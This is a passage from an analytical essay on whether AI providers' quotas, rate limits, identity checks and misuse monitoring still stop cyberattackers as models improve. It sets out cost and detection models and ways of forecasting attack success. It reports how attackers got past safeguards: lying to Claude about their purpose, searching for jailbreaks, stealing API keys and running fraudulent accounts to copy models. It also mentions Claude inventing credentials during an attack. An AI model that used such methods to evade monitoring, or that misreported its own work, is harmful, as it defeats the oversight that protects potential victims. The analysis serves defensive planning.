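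Anthropic has since strengthened verification for all three routes. Requiring live selfies and original documents makes bulk fraud more expensive, and a fake testing firm now has to produce certificates and client work that Anthropic can check against public registers. These measures work best against resellers, who can spend only a little on each of their thousands of accounts. They are less effective against a criminal group that needs only one account, because it can put all its money and effort into one convincing application.

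Anthropic also lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, and advises them to do so when they have stronger evidence. This is fair to honest applicants, whose first application may have lacked a document, but it gives a dishonest applicant up to 52 chances a year to learn what Anthropic accepts, unless reviewers notice the pattern. The verification process therefore needs its own attempt limit, which could work well because each attempt requires a person or company with a checkable history.

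Insiders are a different problem because they can pass identity checks with real documents. Project Glasswing started with about 50 participants and added 150 organisations in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Existing members are moving to Specialized Access. If 200 organisations each filled their 25 places, 5,000 people would have the access with the fewest blocks. Even if 99.9% of them were trustworthy, five would not be. Attackers could also try to steal, buy or extort access from any of the 5,000.

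The programme addresses this by keeping the group small and traceable. In the two higher tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application. If it exceeds its limit of places in Anthropic's developer console, everyone there loses access until it complies. Anthropic keeps records of what members do and can withdraw access at any time. An employee who misuses their access therefore risks their career and probably prosecution, which should deter most insiders. These measures are weaker against someone who has taken over an insider's computer, because the misuse will be recorded as the insider's.

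### Privacy and exclusion

Monitoring members means keeping their conversations. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without their usual filters. The surveillance is a drawback for them because their conversations may describe unrepaired weaknesses in their own systems or a client's. By default, Anthropic also requires that its staff be able to review conversations its automated systems have flagged.

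Anthropic makes an exception for organisations already exempt from data retention for its strongest models. It also plans a system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that will let eligible organisations store the data on cloud infrastructure they control. The exemption solves the privacy problem but gives up some protection against misuse, because nobody can look for patterns across deleted conversations. Customer-controlled storage could be a better compromise if Anthropic's monitoring still works on the data.

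Selective access also gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists other factors that might disqualify even an honest organisation, including the legal environment it works in, the risk that someone could compel it to share its access, and customers that are mainly military, intelligence or police agencies.

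OpenAI replies that it uses objective criteria, including strong identity checks, so that legitimate defenders of any size can qualify. Anthropic replies that independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can get Defense Access, usually within days, and that everyone can still use its ordinary models to review code and fix known flaws. Both replies are reasonable for routine defence, but less so for a freelance penetration tester, whose legal work falls outside what Anthropic offers to individuals.

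Excluding defenders means that some flaws go unfound. ETV Bharat reports that Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July 2026. The figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and fewer than half of the responses stated how many flaws the organisation had fixed, so the benefit to security is uncertain. But a defender who waits months for approval could plausibly leave serious flaws open, and Anthropic says high demand is already delaying its decisions on Red Team Access.

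## How much protection is lost when one or a few attempts suffice?

If an attacker needs only one success, a quota loses nearly all of its effect once the model usually succeeds. The table uses the example from the second section's cost model, in which an attempt costs $20, checking the result is free, and an account costs $100 and allows ten attempts. Only the success rate per attempt, p, varies. "Extra accounts" are the ones the attacker needs after the first, so their cost is the amount the quota adds to the attacker's total.

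| Success rate per attempt | Cost of attempts | Accounts needed on average | Cost of extra accounts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $4,000 | 20.5 | $1,945 | $6,045 |
| 5% | $400 | 2.5 | $149 | $649 |
| 50% | $40 | 1.001 | $0.10 | $140 |
| 90% | $22 | 1.000 | less than a cent | $122 |

The total falls by 98% from the top row to the bottom. In the bottom row, $100 of the $122 pays for an account that the attacker would need even if attempts were unlimited, and the other $22 pays for slightly more than one attempt.

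### Where a quota stops working

An attacker needs a second account only if all B attempts on the first one fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^B. The average number of extra accounts is therefore:

extra accounts = (1 − p)^B / (1 − (1 − p)^B)

The loss depends mostly on the average number of successes an account's full quota would produce, which is pB if each attempt succeeds with probability p and the quota is B attempts. When pB is far below 1, an attacker needs about 1/(pB) accounts, so halving the quota doubles the number of accounts needed. When pB is 1, the attacker needs only about half an account beyond the first on average. When pB is 3, fewer than one attacker in twenty needs a second account. A quota of ten attempts therefore stops mattering at a success rate somewhere between 10% and 30%, and a quota of 100 between 1% and 3%.

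A provider could lower the quota as its models improve, but not below one attempt. With one attempt per account, the attacker needs (1 − p)/p extra accounts on average, which is 199 at a success rate of 0.5%, 1 at 50% and 0.11 at 90%. This quota would cost someone with the 90% model an extra $11 and make the service useless to almost everybody else. Raising the price of an account increases the attacker's costs at any success rate, but an account would have to cost about $6,020 to bring the bottom row back up to $6,045.

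### Fewer failures, less warning

Failed attempts also give the provider time to notice. Suppose each attempt has an independent chance d of exposing the attacker. An attempt then exposes the attacker (with probability d), succeeds unnoticed (p(1 − d)), or fails unnoticed ((1 − p)(1 − d)), in which case the attacker tries again. Adding up the chances of an unnoticed success on the first attempt, the second and so on gives:

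chance of succeeding unexposed = p(1 − d) / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

| Success rate per attempt | Average failures before a success | Chance of succeeding unexposed, d = 1% | The same, d = 10% | Value of d that keeps the chance at 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 33% | 4% | 1% |
| 5% | 19 | 83% | 31% | 9% |
| 50% | 1 | 98% | 82% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 99% | 89% | 65% |

A monitor that detects one attempt in a hundred stops two-thirds of the attackers who use the weak model, because most of them need so many attempts. To stop the same share of attackers using a model that succeeds half the time, the monitor would have to detect half of all attempts.

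The chance of exposure may not stay the same, though. An attempt to break into a network can contain thousands of requests, and a monitor could notice any of them. A monitor with an independent 0.1% chance of noticing each request would have a 95% chance of noticing at least one in an attempt with 3,000 requests. The real figure would probably be lower because requests within one attempt resemble each other, but a long attempt is still easier to notice than a single answer.

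The formula also counts an exposed attacker as defeated, which is too optimistic. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. The group broke into a handful of its targets. If a model succeeds on its first attempt, exposing the attacker does little for the victim unless it happens during that attempt.

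### How well the assumptions hold

In the tables, the attacker pays for the attempts and the accounts, but attackers who steal access often pay for neither. Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet* describes a startup founder who was charged $449 for Anthropic and OpenAI services that hackers had used overnight. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys and mixed the campaign's traffic with the key owners' own. The first row of the cost table far overstates what such an attacker pays, so a stronger model that needs fewer attempts removes less protection. Theft also reduces the chance of exposure, because the activity appears under somebody else's name. A low spending cap on the victim's account would still stop the thief from using it once the cap was reached.

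Checking results isn't always free either, even in hacking. In the espionage campaign, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its reports. In one sequence Anthropic describes, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of the model's work. If ten minutes of that person's time costs $10, checking adds $2,000 to the first row of the cost table and $11 to the last, so this cost also falls as fewer retries are needed.

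An average success rate can also hide big differences between targets, as the second section showed, so a quota can fail to protect some targets while still protecting others. Suppose a model with an average success rate of 50% succeeds 99.5% of the time against half of its targets and 0.5% of the time against the rest. An attack on an easy target costs about $120, while an attack on a hard one still costs $6,045, including $1,945 due to the quota.

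Live attacks also succeed much less often than attacks in the best test results. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, or 33%. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* describes agents that tried more than 1,200 websites and broke into more than 100, or roughly 8%. These are successes per target, and some targets may have taken several attempts. The attackers also used a mix of models, some old or cheap. But 8% is close to the threshold for a quota of ten, so such a quota would still have had some effect on an attacker with these tools who wanted only one victim.

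### The case that limits become nearly worthless

The remaining protection could disappear quickly with a stronger model. On the simulated network Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. A provider counting on a gradual decline in which to adjust its quotas would not have had one on this task.

Each attempt also takes attackers very little effort. The hacker in NDTV's report gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The whole campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $4 per website and $50 per successful break-in. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* describes a criminal who had already broken into a company's cloud systems and then combined one written prompt with a set of prepared instructions. The resulting system collected thousands of login details in under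 six hours. A quota on the number of prompts a person types would not have stopped that operation.

Critics can therefore argue that attempt limits now mostly inconvenience honest customers. To hinder a capable attacker, a quota would have to allow less than one full attempt, and customers wouldn't pay for that. Attackers will also have alternatives to a provider that limits them. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects models that anyone can download to match the hacking ability of the GPT-6 Astra models during 2027.

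This argument seems essentially right to me, and hard to answer, when an attacker needs only one success at a task the model does reliably.

The replies to this argument concern attackers who need many successes, must get past the safeguards, face a harder task or have to complete a long chain of steps.

### Harms that need volume

An attacker who wants many successes still has to make at least as many attempts, unless one attempt can produce several. Each account yields pB successes on average, so 1,000 successes take 1,000/(pB) accounts. In the example, that is 20,000 accounts at a success rate of 0.5% and 111 at 90%. Under the same quota, the average number of successes per account rises 180-fold, and the average cost per success, including accounts, falls from $6,000 to $33. The attacker still has to run 111 accounts, which gives the provider a network to find.

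Copying a model is the clearest example of a harm that needs many queries, since the copier wants the answers themselves. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), the number of queries is limited by the copier's money, the provider's quotas, rate limits and monitoring, and the copier's ability to get around them. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges, made from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts between May and July 2026. That is about 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with about 670 in the earlier campaigns that Anthropic described. If a quota had held each account to 670, the same campaign would have needed about 225,000 accounts, and a better model would not have reduced that number.

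At the peak of the espionage campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second and corrected this the next day. The correction matters a lot for rate limits, because even ten requests a second would be 600 a minute, less than a sixth of what Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows. A rate limit designed for ordinary business use would not have slowed the campaign, even if all the traffic had come from one account. Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic did not say how the attackers spread their activity over accounts.

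According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the attack gave the attackers away. Volume was therefore useful to the provider as evidence, though not as something to cap, but it isn't reliable evidence of danger. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave this group the maximum risk score of 100, even though the group used about as many hacking techniques as dozens of groups with medium scores.

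One attempt can also produce many victims. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals who broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Limiting agent runs or tokens does not cap the damage in a case like this, because the damage depends on who the provider's customers are.

Attackers may also run into limits of their own before they reach the provider's. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that when a company tried to pay hackers, they told it to wait until they had capacity. If collecting ransoms is the bottleneck, a quota reduces the criminals' income only if it limits them to fewer victims than they can handle.

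### The search for a request that gets through

Even with a stronger model, getting a request past the safeguards may take many tries. If the safeguards let a given request through with probability s, and the model then succeeds with probability p, an attempt works with probability sp. If s is 0.5% and p is 90%, sp is 0.45%, and a quota of ten attempts per account means an attacker needs about 22 extra accounts. Good safeguards can therefore make the quota useful again by making retries necessary.

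*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested four models with budgets of 10 to 100 tries. A limit helped considerably with the models that were hardest to compromise but made little difference to the others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined 159 harmful requests to leading AI systems. Across requests, the chance of success per try had a long tail of very low values, so some requests kept failing after many tries.

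But an attacker pays for this search once and can use the result repeatedly. Once the attacker finds a method that works, s is close to 1 until the provider fixes the weakness, and the cost falls back to the level in the bottom rows of the table. In the example, the 22 extra accounts cost $2,200, which is $22 per attack when spread over 100 later attacks.

Attackers can also find a way past safeguards quickly. In the espionage campaign, the attackers got Claude to cooperate by lying about who they were and what the work was for. Researchers who recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a compromised server found that the attacker had easily bypassed most of the agents' safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. An attacker who meets stronger safeguards may switch to another model. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek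 AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who used DeepSeek for work that Western models refused.

The strongest models have a better record so far. In the cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards. That fits the idea that a strong model is protected when it is hard to find a way past its safeguards, although Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

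### Harder tasks

As easy tasks stop needing retries, attackers may move on to tasks that still do. An attacker who switches from a task with a 90% success rate to one with a 0.5% rate moves from the bottom row of the cost table to the top, and the quota regains its full effect.

Guru and colleagues found signs of such a shift among 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Attackers asked for less help preparing malware and phishing messages, and more help with work inside a victim's network, such as finding accounts and extracting data automatically. Better detection may explain part of the increase. Work inside a network was still rare, since only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move from one machine to another.

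Attackers who attempt harder tasks can need many tries. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Chinese-speaking group whose agents searched security products around the clock for unknown flaws, testing and rewriting each exploit until it worked. One of the group's workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. A tight limit on tokens or running time would have slowed that work.

None of the operations in the report depended on an entirely novel technique. Attackers usually got in through stolen passwords, exposed services and devices that had not been updated. Anthropic concludes that cheaper attacks make previously marginal targets worthwhile and encourage attackers to try more of them. That suggests a move towards more victims at least as much as towards harder ones.

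Harder tasks also become easier as models improve. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, so any effect a quota regains on harder tasks may be temporary.

### Operations with many steps

A long operation can fail even if each step often works. If an operation has ten steps and each independently works half the time, a full run succeeds on average once in 1,024 tries. A quota well below that number would seem to stop most attackers before they succeed.

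The same multiplication makes protection fall faster than the reliability of each step rises. If each step of the ten-step operation works 90% of the time, about one run in three succeeds. The number of runs needed has fallen more than 350-fold, although each step is less than twice as reliable as before. A single run's chance of success reaches the 10% threshold when each step works about 79% of the time, and 30% when each step works about 89% of the time. With a quota of ten runs, almost all the loss of protection happens between those two levels of reliability.

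An agent can also retry a step within the same attempt, and a quota on attempts does not count those retries. If each step works half the time, allowing up to three tries per step raises its success rate to 87.5%, and a ten-step run succeeds about once in four attempts instead of once in 1,024. On Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools when something failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Even at that rate, each step of a ten-step operation would need to work about 97.5% of the time.

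Retrying is easier when nobody is monitoring the network, as on Zero Energy, where the machines had only automated protection. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. On a monitored network, a failed step may alert the victim, who can then shut the attacker out. Mathur quotes AISI's view that a real attacker would also have to get initial access and avoid or outpace any team defending the network. The multiplication argument is therefore strongest where the victim can end the attack after one mistake. The victim's own defences provide that protection, and a provider's quota adds to it only if the attacker has to start again.

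### Whether attackers wait for better models

All this evidence comes from attackers who have already acted. If the most capable attackers are holding back, the evidence could make today's limits look more effective than they are.

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* sets out a simple model of that choice. An attacker has a method for getting past safeguards and can use it now or save it for a stronger model. The chance that the method still works halves every h months. Its value, if it works, grows by one unit each time the models' capabilities double, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting t months is therefore:

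U(t) = 2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/τ)

The method's expected value is highest at t = h/ln 2 − τ, where h is the method's half-life and τ is the doubling time, or at zero if that is negative. The essay uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, based on growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. With that doubling time, waiting is better than using the method now if its half-life is longer than about three months. If the half-life is a year, the best time to use the method is 13 months from now. It would have only a 47% chance of still working but would be worth four times as much as today if it did, so its expected value would be 1.9 times today's.

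In the cost table, an attack that costs $6,045 with the weak model costs $140 once the success rate reaches 50%, so an attacker who can't afford it today might postpone it instead of giving up. A quota gives the attacker a further reason to wait. On the Firefox test, a similar improvement took only about six months. If attackers are waiting, a low number of attacks under a tight quota would be weak evidence that the quota had prevented any.

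The model leaves out several reasons to act now. Criminals need income, rivals may reach the victim first, and the victim may fix the weakness. Safeguards may also improve abruptly when a new AI model is released, which would reduce a saved method's usefulness more than a steady decline would.

Many attackers don't wait for better models. Claims Journal (2026) carried a Reuters report on break-ins that used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much less capable model than Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5, although Reuters could not establish how much the agent had contributed. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a criminal group that wanted a better model and tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model. All of them failed, and the group kept attacking companies with the models it already had.

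Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that experts link the attacks of autumn 2026 to stronger models. The timing alone doesn't show whether the attackers had been waiting for such models or had been trying all along and began to succeed more often.

Observed misuse is probably a fair guide to criminals who need a steady supply of victims, because they lose income if they delay. It is a much poorer guide to a government agency or a small group planning one serious attack, which loses little by waiting a year. These attackers also need only one success, so a quota has the least effect on them once the model is reliable.

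## How can a developer test now whether limits will hold for a stronger model?

A developer can get a rough answer by letting today's model try each harmful task many times. If the model succeeds at least once in 100 attempts, a stronger model may well succeed on its first. The developer can then calculate how much the planned limits would hinder an attacker whose model succeeds that often.

This method forecasts exact success rates poorly, mainly because nobody knows in advance how many attempts by today's model will equal one attempt by the next. It also misses tasks at which today's model never succeeds. But it is a better basis for a quota than today's success rate alone, which will almost certainly be out of date soon after the next release.

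### The procedure

The table separates the steps that developers already carry out from those that are inferences.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose tasks that resemble the misuse of concern and have an automatic check | Established practice |
| 2. Run today's model many times on each task, with deployment limits and safeguards off | Established practice |
| 3. Estimate each task's success rate per attempt (p) and its pass@k | Established practice, if k is no larger than the number of runs |
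| 4. Treat today's pass@k as a later model's success rate on one attempt | Inference |
| 5. Recalculate the planned limits at that higher rate | Inference, using standard arithmetic |

Developers already test safeguards against a stated attempt budget. In September, Anthropic had an AI attacker try to get harmful work out of its safeguarded models, with a limit of 400 calls to the model under test. The attacker made eight runs against each model.

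The closest precedent for step 4 is PassUntil, a method from Hu, Liu and colleagues' *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023). They sampled small models up to 100,000 times per problem, stopping after the first success or two. This let them measure success rates of about 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero. They then fitted a curve to the smaller models' results and predicted the largest model's score on a programming test with a deviation of 0.05%.

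That result supports the idea that a weak model's rare successes can help predict a stronger model's performance. But Hu and colleagues varied little except model size, whereas a company's next model usually differs in its data and training methods too. They also needed several models to fit the curve, and on some tasks the success rate rose faster than the curve predicted.

Step 5 is simple once the developer has chosen k. If today's model succeeds with probability p, the stand-in for the later model succeeds with probability p′ = 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that an attacker fails on all B attempts in a quota is then:

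(1 − p′)^B = (1 − p)^(kB)

A quota of B attempts with the later model therefore protects a task as well as a quota of kB attempts does with today's model. For example, if k is 100 and the developer would not be comfortable giving every customer 1,000 attempts today, a quota of ten won't be enough for the later model.

### Testing the stand-in on Firefox

The Firefox exploits that Claude Opus 4.6 rarely managed and Claude Mythos Preview usually did offer a test on a jump that has already happened. In its original experiment, Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 several hundred times from different starting points, spent about $4,000 and got two working exploits. That is a success rate of roughly 0.5% to 1%. Mythos Preview's rate was 72.4%. The number of independent attempts Opus 4.6 would have needed to match it is:

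k = ln(1 − p′) / ln(1 − p)

This gives about 130 attempts if Opus 4.6 succeeded 1% of the time and about 260 if it succeeded 0.5% of the time. At the 0.8% that Anthropic recorded in the later, standardised version of the test, it gives 160.

A developer with these results in early 2026 could have calculated that Opus 4.6 would succeed at least once in 160 attempts about 72% of the time, but would have had no reason to choose 160 attempts rather than 10 or 1,000. At the time, Anthropic concluded that Claude was much better at finding these bugs than at exploiting them, although it also called the two successes concerning. The estimate is also imprecise, because two successes in 250 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.9%. Across that range, k, the number of attempts needed for a 72% chance of at least one success, varies from about 1,300 to 45.

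Other measures of the same two models give quite different values of k. The table uses the rates that *Firefox 147* lists for partial control of the program, and Cheng and colleagues' results on ExploitGym, a larger set of software flaws.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 attempts needed to match one by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, full exploit | 0.8% | 72.4% | 160 |
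| Firefox, at least partial control | 15.2% | 84.0% | 11 |
| Firefox without the two easiest flaws, at least partial control | 7.6% | 85.2% | 24 |
| Firefox without the two easiest flaws, full exploit | about 0% | 4.4% | at least 4, no upper limit |
| ExploitGym, intended flaw | 1.7% | 17% | 11 |

The next jump was much smaller. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of single attempts at the original Firefox test, about the same as the 97.9% chance Mythos Preview would have had of succeeding at least once in three attempts. A developer who had planned for another 160-fold jump would have been far too pessimistic on this measure, though scores on the test had also nearly reached the maximum.

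The choice of k can decide whether a quota looks useful. Suppose today's model succeeds at a task 0.8% of the time and the quota is ten attempts, which gives an attacker an 8% chance of success. If one attempt by the next model is worth 11 of today's (k = 11), the chance rises to 59%. At k = 24 it is 85%, and at k = 160 success is practically certain. Setting k too low leaves the quota too loose, so a cautious developer would plan for the largest jump it has seen between its own models, not the average one.

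### Why differences between bugs matter

The calculations above assume that every trial has the same chance of success. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could turn only one of the Firefox bugs into an exploit, and only unreliably, while Mythos Preview could do so with four.

The values in the table are lower bounds, because differences in success rate between starting points can only increase the number of attempts needed. Suppose Opus 4.6 had succeeded in 8% of attempts from one in ten starting points and never from the rest. Its average would still have been 0.8%, but it would have succeeded from at most 10% of starting points however many attempts it made, so no value of k would have matched 72.4%.

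On the original Firefox test, this problem may be smaller than it looks. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs, regardless of where the trial started, so the 250 trials were fairly close to 250 attempts at one task. In ExploitGym, each flaw is a separate task, and each model appears to have tried it only once, so the value of 11 is much less reliable.

A developer can reduce the problem by estimating p and pass@k for each task separately and averaging only at the end.

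### What repeated sampling can't preview

If a model's chance of success on a single attempt (p) is zero, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts (pass@k) is zero for every k, so a pass@k of zero can't show whether the next model will succeed. Earlier models produced no full exploits on the standard test software, so their counts of full exploits did not indicate that Mythos Preview would fully exploit 21 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench.

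But a count of zero doesn't prove that p is zero. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) notes that a language model gives every valid answer some probability, so any answer could eventually appear. It therefore counts a question as within a model's reach only if p is above a small threshold, typically 0.1% to 1%. For a developer, "p is zero" similarly means that p is too small to detect in the runs it has done. After n straight failures, p is probably below 3/n, which is 1% for 300 failures. But six straight failures on one flaw are compatible with a success rate as high as 39%.

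A model can also score zero because of how the developer runs the test. Cheng and colleagues mention one other model that fully exploited two of the ExploitBench flaws, but only when run with proprietary software. On the Firefox test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced essentially no full exploits until Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs, and then succeeded in 0.8% of trials. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet had identified those two bugs as the best candidates, failed to exploit them and explored the others less. Before recording a zero, a developer should therefore vary the starting point, run the model with the best available software and allow a large token budget.

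Partial progress can give some warning when there are no full successes. Opus 4.6 had already begun to make progress on ExploitBench's intermediate steps, and it gained at least partial control in 15.2% of the Firefox trials. A developer can use such results to decide which tasks to watch, but they don't provide a success rate for the quota formula.

A developer could also train today's model further on the task and see how soon it starts to succeed. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) used results from models trained on varying amounts of task data to predict when larger models would acquire an ability. On all four tasks, the predictions fell within 0.1 nats (a unit of prediction error) of the point where the ability appeared. The tasks included school mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge questions, so the method might work less well for exploits. The developer would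 also be training a model to attack software and would have to guard it closely.

### How many runs each task needs

If a developer has run a task n times and seen s successes, the standard estimate of pass@k is:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the fraction is the chance that k runs drawn at random from the results are all failures. With two successes in 20 runs, the estimate of pass@10 is 76%. Putting p = 10% into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^10 gives 65%, and this method underestimates pass@10 on average. The standard estimate needs at least k runs, so measuring pass@160 directly takes at least 160 runs of every task. At $15 a run, in line with Anthropic's original Firefox experiment, 50 tasks would cost $120,000.

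A developer who saves money by making fewer runs per task can't generally make up for it by testing more tasks, as Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. With n runs on each randomly chosen task, the success counts determine pass@k only for k up to n. For any larger k, there are sets of tasks that produce the same counts but have different values of pass@k, and testing more tasks doesn't tell them apart.

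Suppose a developer runs a model once per task on two sets of tasks. In the first set, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task. In the second, it always succeeds at half the tasks and never at the rest. Both sets show a 50% success rate, even with a million tasks in each, but a second attempt raises the share of solved tasks to 75% in the first set and leaves it at 50% in the second. In general, if p is the model's chance of solving a given task in one attempt, pass@k depends on the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^k across the tasks. With n runs per task, a developer can estimate only the first n of these averages. In special cases those n averages determine the rest, but a developer can't count on that.

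Singh and Singh measured the effect on public data in which older models had made 10,000 attempts at each problem. For one model and a set of maths problems, 3.1% of the problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. An evaluation with 16 runs per problem could have placed that share anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%, even with unlimited problems. With 64 runs, the range narrowed to 3.1% to 3.2%. The uncertainty often comes from tasks with a success rate between 1/k and 1/n, which a model rarely solves in n runs but usually solves at least once in k. However, the share of such tasks isn't a reliable measure of the uncertainty.

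This result applies to the average over a population of tasks. For a single task with independent attempts, p determines pass@k, but a small p is hard to measure precisely. Sixteen failures in sixteen attempts are compatible with any p up to about 17%, so pass@160 could be anything from zero to nearly 100%.

A developer who can't afford k runs per task has to assume something about how difficulty varies. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that best explain the observed counts. If B(x, y) is the beta function, the forecast is then:

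pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

They also direct each new run to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favour of the task with the fewest attempts. This helps because hard tasks determine pass@k when k is large, and it hardly matters then whether a task is solved 25% or 75% of the time. On programming problems, maths problems and harmful requests, their forecasts came closer to the results of 10,000 attempts per problem than those of earlier methods, one of which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

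Singh and Singh found that beta forecasts still made errors on the public data. In the maths example, a forecast based on 64 runs per problem gave an unsolved share of 4.3% after 1,000 attempts, while the best estimate was 3.0%. For a set of easier problems, the forecast was 0.001% and the best estimate was about 200 times higher, at 0.2%. Neither error matters much for setting a quota, because the share of tasks solved was off by at most about one percentage point, and the uncertainty about k is far larger.

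Meir and colleagues proposed saving attempts by going through the unsolved tasks in rounds. Developers can also use this method to check how difficulty varies, with fewer attempts than a full evaluation needs. Dividing the number of tasks unsolved at the start of each round by the number solved in it gives a ratio that rises roughly linearly from round to round, with slope 1/α, where α is the exponent of the power law for unsolved tasks. With one small model, 15 rounds gave the same exponent as a full evaluation with 100 attempts per problem. Singh and Singh's proof applies here too, because a fixed number of runs can't establish that the same exponent holds for tasks too hard to have been solved yet.

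All these methods assume that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who use one failure to improve the next attempt, so a developer should treat the forecast pass@k as an underestimate for tasks where feedback helps. Kazdan and colleagues also couldn't measure success rates below about 1 in 10,000.

### A safety case that includes the safeguards

Repeated sampling with safeguards off measures what the model can do, but not how much the safeguards would slow an attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines both measurements. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this one, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a set threshold.

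Clymer and colleagues consider novice attackers with less than $30,000, who must spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. They call such an effort an attempt, but it may involve many requests to the model, so "project" is a clearer word here. The hypothetical developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, uses classifiers to check requests and answers, verifies customers' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests and repairs newly found weaknesses every day.

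In the *main evaluation*, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. A red team, which the developer pays to defeat its safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to these requests. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer without safeguards) and records how long the team took.

During this evaluation, the system tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score, but the developer doesn't ban anyone. Real bans would make testers spend much of their time replacing accounts, and the results would vary more. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by the UK's AISI, whose staff contributed to the paper, gives a similar reason for splitting up the work: testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical.

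A separate *ban evaluation* sets the penalty for each ban. Another red team tries to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and the penalty is the time this takes. Because the testers can't break the law, experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that a real attacker might use. Suppose a tester spends 30 hours getting five requests answered and would have been banned once. If replacing an account takes 20 hours, the total is 50 hours, or ten hours per request.

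For each tester, these results give a *safeguard evasion cost curve* that relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests answered. The developer combines the curves and extends them to larger numbers of requests.

### From hours to expected harm

The *uplift model* converts this time into risk. Its main assumption is that people give up on projects that take too long. If N novices start a project each year and each success does damage D, the expected harm per year is:

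expected harm = N × D × ∫ S(t) f(t) dt

Here S(t) is the chance that a project succeeds if the novice spends time t on it, and f(t) is the *willingness-to-pay distribution*, which describes how much time novices are willing to spend. Experts estimate both. The uplift is the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant.

The evasion curve tells the developer how S(t) changes when the safeguards are on. If a novice makes Q requests per hour without safeguards, r requests take r/Q hours. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) hours, then:

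S_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = S_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

The novice reaches the same chance of success as before, but later, and some will have given up by then.

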